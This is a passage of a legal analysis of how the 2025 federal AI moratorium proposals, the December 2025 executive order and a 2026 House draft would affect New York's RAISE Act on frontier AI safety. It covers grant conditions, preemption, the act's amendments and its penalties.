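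The main difficulty with their argument is that the airline law was a direct ban, whereas the Senate pause was part of a grant program. Courts are often reluctant to let third parties sue over the conditions of federal grants. That objection is stronger against a company that sues first than against one defending itself, since a judge would be reluctant to order a company to pay a penalty that federal law forbids the state to seek. Only the attorney general can enforce RAISE, so a developer might have been able to rely on the defense alone.

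### New York's three options

Under the 27 June text, New York could have avoided the pause by refusing the new money. RAISE could then have taken effect on schedule, and the attorney general could have enforced it in full. The developer in the stolen-weights example would have had no federal defense based on the pause. New York would have given up a grant of perhaps $7 million and faced whatever pressure Lutnick chose to apply.

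If New York had accepted the money and honored the condition attached to it, RAISE would have gone unenforced until mid-2035, much as under the House ban. The state would also have had to certify its compliance in its regular BEAD reports. The executive branch runs the state's broadband program, so Governor Hochul could perhaps have suspended RAISE in practice by taking a grant, without vetoing the bill.

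The worst option was to accept the money and enforce RAISE anyway. Any developer New York sued could have cited the pause, and Commerce could have moved to withdraw the state's broadband award. The amount at risk might have shrunk by the time RAISE took effect. NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal New York Overview* (2026), with figures updated in December 2025, puts the cost of the state's planned projects at $287,240,266, well below its allocation. Even then, New York would have risked almost 29 times the maximum fine for a first violation.

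Accepting the money would have been risky for New York even without RAISE, because the pause also covered the state's other AI laws. It is unclear, for example, whether the state's law on addictive social media feeds would have counted as one. If New York had enforced that law and a court had later ruled that it counted, the state would have broken the pause by mistake. Because the grant was so small, refusing it looks like the obvious choice, provided the state believed Cruz's assurance that its existing money was safe.

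Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz’s Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium* reports that AI companies were split over putting BEAD money at risk. One company that favored Cruz's approach said states would be more cautious about "costly AI mandates when they stand to lose federal grants". The threat of losing $664.6 million would have been a real deterrent, but a weak one if only $7 million was at stake.

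### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

On 29 June Cruz agreed new terms with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium. She was worried about its effect on state laws covering child sexual abuse material and on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects recording artists from AI imitations of their voices. Their amendment, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, cut the pause from ten years to five and kept the link to the new $500 million. The deal collapsed the next day, but its wording would have mattered for RAISE if New York had taken the money.

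The amendment expanded the exception for generally applicable laws by giving examples, including laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. It also required that such a law be able to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

In *The AI Moratorium*, a second commentary they published that evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that the burden test would defeat the purpose of the list. A comma before the test suggested that it applied to every example, not just the last. The ELVIS Act almost exclusively targets AI, so it would probably fail the test. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, made the same objection more broadly, arguing that many laws against AI harms necessarily place a disproportionate burden on AI.

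RAISE does not belong to any of the named categories, but that alone would not have ruled it out, because "such as" made them examples rather than a complete list. New York could have argued that if the drafters considered a law like the ELVIS Act generally applicable, a law aimed at AI could qualify too. Under that argument, RAISE would have been a public safety law that happened to address one dangerous technology.

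The argument is inventive, but RAISE would still have had to pass the burden test, which required a law to avoid both "undue" and "disproportionate" burdens. New York had a fair case that the burden was not "undue", since RAISE applies only to companies that have spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. It would have been much harder to show that the burden was not "disproportionate", because all of RAISE's duties fall on AI developers.

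The amendment also removed New York's best argument from the House exceptions, that RAISE was exempt merely because it charged no fee. To be exempt under the amendment, a law had to meet the condition on fees and either promote AI or impose no special requirements on it. New York could not have escaped the pause by adding criminal penalties to RAISE either, because neither the 5 June draft nor the compromise included the House exception for them.

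The attorney general would have kept one limited option. If a developer voluntarily published a safety protocol and lied in it, New York might have been able to sue under its general law on deceptive practices, which the amendment specifically protected. That law would not have helped against a developer that published nothing.

The shorter pause was the most useful part of the deal for RAISE. If New York had taken the money, it could have started enforcing the law in July 2030 instead of July 2035. The new money would have remained available until 30 September 2030, almost three months after the pause ended. In theory, New York could have enforced RAISE throughout the five years and then applied for any money that was left.

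## What the 99–1 vote settled for the RAISE Act

Blackburn backed out of her deal with Cruz on the night of 30 June, less than 24 hours after they made it, during an all-night series of Senate votes on the budget bill. She joined two Democrats, Cantwell and Ed Markey of Massachusetts, in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium entirely, and the Senate adopted it 99–1 early on 1 July. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025).

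### Why Cruz voted to remove his own provision

Cruz had already conceded by the time of the vote. He suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted, but Axios reports that she asked for a recorded vote. If Cruz had voted no, the moratorium would still have been defeated, 98–2.

Cruz gave no sign that he had changed his mind about state AI laws. He told the Senate that the compromise would have passed "easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. He also said that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", and he partly blamed "outside interests" for its failure, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

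The final margin therefore exaggerates the Senate's opposition to a moratorium. Andrews counts Blackburn among four Republican senators who had openly opposed the provision since the Senate debate began. If all 47 Democratic caucus members had voted with those four, the amendment would have had 51 votes. Without Blackburn it would have had 50, and an amendment fails on a tie. This count is rough because other Republicans may have had private doubts, but it suggests that Cruz was not bluffing about the deal.

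### Whether the vote endorsed laws like RAISE

The senators who led the opposition were mostly thinking about other laws. In her floor speech, Blackburn complained that Congress had failed to pass online privacy legislation, the No Fakes Act and the COPIED Act, while the states had acted. Cantwell's examples were robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles. Axios reports that Republican opponents valued AI laws their own states already had and disliked putting broadband grants at risk. None of these reasons concerns catastrophic risks from frontier models, and RAISE was not yet law.

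Blackburn's argument that states should be free to act where Congress has not extends to RAISE by analogy, since it applies to frontier safety at least as well as to deepfakes. But her objection to blocking state laws lasted only "until" Congress passed preemptive legislation, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. Cantwell also said that removing the moratorium gave the Senate time to write a national AI framework. Either senator could therefore later vote for a federal law that displaced RAISE without contradicting anything she said that night.

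The vote was a defeat for the companies RAISE would regulate. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority for major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and says that the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it. However, the vote is not evidence that senators had weighed the New York bill and approved of it.

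The vote also gave RAISE no legal protection. Congress did not pass a law confirming that states may regulate frontier AI, and a later Congress could still enact the same ban. The House could in theory have restored the ban before the budget bill reached the president. When Trump signed H.R. 1 without it on 4 July, RAISE was still an unsigned bill, which Hochul could veto or insist on changing.

### The signature and the 2026 amendments

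Five months later, on 8 December, *Trump’s Ban on State AI Safeguards is a Reckless Giveaway* (Gounardes and Bores, 2025) described RAISE as still awaiting the governor's signature. Later that week, Bores told NPR that the bill was in "active negotiation" with Hochul and might change (*President Trump moves to block state AI laws*, UPR). He listed its three main duties for developers: to publish and follow a safety plan, to disclose critical safety incidents, and to hold back any model that failed the developer's own tests.

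Hochul signed the bill before the end of December. Amendments in 2026 brought it closer to SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which had taken effect that January. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the amended statute, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the new penalties.

| | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended |
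|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | All frontier developers, with extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Harm the law addresses | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Safety plan | Published safety and security protocol | Published frontier AI safety framework, for the larger developers |
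| Dangerous models | Developer may not deploy them | No such rule among the duties Bot Mutiny lists |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, with a different definition of an incident |
| Registration | None | Required for the larger developers |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Of Bores's three duties, publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents survived. The third, the rule against releasing dangerous models, appears to be gone.

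Under the bill as passed, the theft of model weights in the earlier example was reportable because it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law covers theft of weights that "results in death or bodily injury". If the thieves had only offered the weights to a group that wanted a biological weapon, and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer might not have had to report the theft. The attorney general could also seek at most $1 million for a first missed report, a tenth of the old maximum.

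### Whether the amendments would have changed the legal answer

The amended law would still have been unenforceable under the House ban. It applies only to frontier AI, so it is not generally applicable. It requires developers to publish a framework, which is documentation, and to report incidents, which is also documentation or at least an "other requirement". Because the amended law has no rule on deployment, New York could have argued more plausibly that RAISE does not limit or restrict AI models, but the ban also covered laws "otherwise regulating" them.

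The amendments may even have weakened New York's case. Its best argument under the House exceptions was that RAISE charged no fee, though this worked only if meeting the fee condition was enough by itself. The law now includes registration fees, according to 張 (2026), in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*. New York would have had to justify the fee, partly by showing that it charged the same for comparable systems, which would be hard because the law applies only to frontier AI.

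Under the later Senate versions, the moratorium's effect on the RAISE Act would still have depended on whether New York took the new broadband money. If it had, the act's lighter duties would have helped the state argue that RAISE placed no "undue" burden on AI under the 29 June compromise. They would have done little to help it argue that the burden was not "disproportionate", since the duties still fall only on AI developers.

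### When RAISE takes effect, and how long a ban would have lasted

The bill as passed would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after becoming law. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers must register by then through a portal the state opened on 10 November 2026. A new office in the Department of Financial Services runs the portal, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead enforcement.

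A ten-year ban starting on 4 July 2025 would have lasted until July 2035. The RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027, so the ban would have covered about eight and a half of its first ten years. The five-year version in the Blackburn–Cruz compromise would have covered about three and a half of those years, and only if New York had taken the grant.

The delay lowered these shares. If RAISE had taken effect in March 2026, the ten-year ban would have covered about 93 percent of the law's first decade, and the five-year version about 43 percent. Under either version, the companies would have had years to release new models before New York could enforce the law, and the state might well have rewritten it again in the meantime.

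### The December 2025 executive order

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, while Hochul was still negotiating over RAISE. According to Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), the order required the US attorney general to set up a task force to contest any state law that was more than "minimally burdensome", and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found problematic. It also threatened to restrict broadband and other grants to states with AI laws. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) wrongly describes the order as banning states from enforcing their AI laws.

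All of these are instructions to federal officials. A president cannot void a state law by executive order or forbid a state to enforce one. To stop New York from enforcing RAISE, the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal law, for instance by placing too heavy a burden on interstate commerce. If H.R. 1 had included the House ban, a developer could have cited it as a defense. Bores told NPR that the attorney general, or any company, could have sued over laws like his before the order, and that none had.

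The threat to grants resembles the Senate's broadband versions of the moratorium, but Congress controls federal spending and had just declined to attach this condition. When the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills, it noted that Congress had earlier rejected an amendment authorizing such seizures. New York could argue that the moratorium's removal counts against the president in the same way, which might be the only legal use it could make of the 99–1 vote. The argument would be weaker if an existing statute already gave the Commerce Department enough discretion over the grants to impose the condition.

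The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over RAISE. In mid-June 2026, the Associated Press found no indication that the administration had sued any state over an AI law or withheld money under the order. StateScoop's 18 November report on New York's enforcement plans mentions no federal suit. The administration has also shown more interest in other laws. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal that summer singled out Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, which Colorado had already repealed.

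The federal government could still sue over RAISE, though. The White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, but RAISE deals with biological weapons and models that escape human control, so it does not fit neatly into any of those categories. The government may also see more reason to sue once New York begins enforcing the law.

### The 2026 House draft

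A federal statute is the more serious threat. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, who had defended the House ban in committee, released a discussion draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Section 121 of the draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would bar states from having laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

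| | House ban, May 2025 | Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What states could not do | Enforce the laws it covered | Establish, continue in effect or enforce them |
| Laws covered | Those regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems | Those specifically regulating the development of AI models |
| Laws on released models | Covered | Exempt |
| Length | Ten years | Three years, unless Congress renews it |
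| Federal rules for frontier developers | None | Transparency rules and independent audits |

The draft is narrower than the 2025 text in most respects, but its prohibition is worded more strongly. The House ban would have left RAISE on the books. Under the draft, New York could not even "continue in effect" a covered provision. That would bring the provision much closer to being void and make it harder for the state, once the three-year ban ended, to punish conduct that took place during it.

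Whether the draft would preempt RAISE depends on the duty. The draft defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. New York would probably lose the parts of the safety framework that govern testing and decisions before release. It could probably keep incident reports about models already on the market, because the draft exempts laws on activities "upon or after" deployment. It might also keep transparency reports if they are due when a model is released. Registration is harder to classify because training a model triggers the requirement, whether or not the model is on sale.

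In 2025, New York could have argued that models a developer used only in-house fell outside the House ban because they had never entered interstate commerce. Under section 121, their treatment would depend on whether giving a model to the company's own staff makes it "available for use". If it does, the developer has deployed the model, and New York could regulate what happens after deployment.

The draft is also easier to defend against the Tenth Amendment objection. The House ban restricted the states without regulating any AI company, whereas the draft would impose federal duties on frontier developers. Those with annual revenue above $500 million would have to hire licensed outside auditors twice a year. New York's attorney general could opt in to receive the audit reports and sue over breaches of the audit rules for up to $1 million per violation. Each day of a continuing violation would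 count separately, so the total could exceed the penalties in the amended RAISE Act. However, New York could not sue over the same violations if the US attorney general sued first.

As a separate bill, the draft would probably need 60 votes in the Senate. The Associated Press reports that key members of both parties criticized it within days of its release, and a coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress to reject it. On 18 November, StateScoop still described it as a discussion draft that had to be formally introduced and split into separate bills for individual committees.

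One such bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced in July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the larger draft. Its sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Despite that aim, the act would displace RAISE only if it had a clause preempting state law or if the two laws conflicted. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

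New York lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting requirement instead of its own if the state decides that the federal one is at least substantially equivalent. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) suggests that such clauses make a court less likely to find a state law impliedly preempted, meaning displaced by a federal law that does not expressly say so. New York's clause covers only incident reports, and it would not protect the law against an express ban like section 121.
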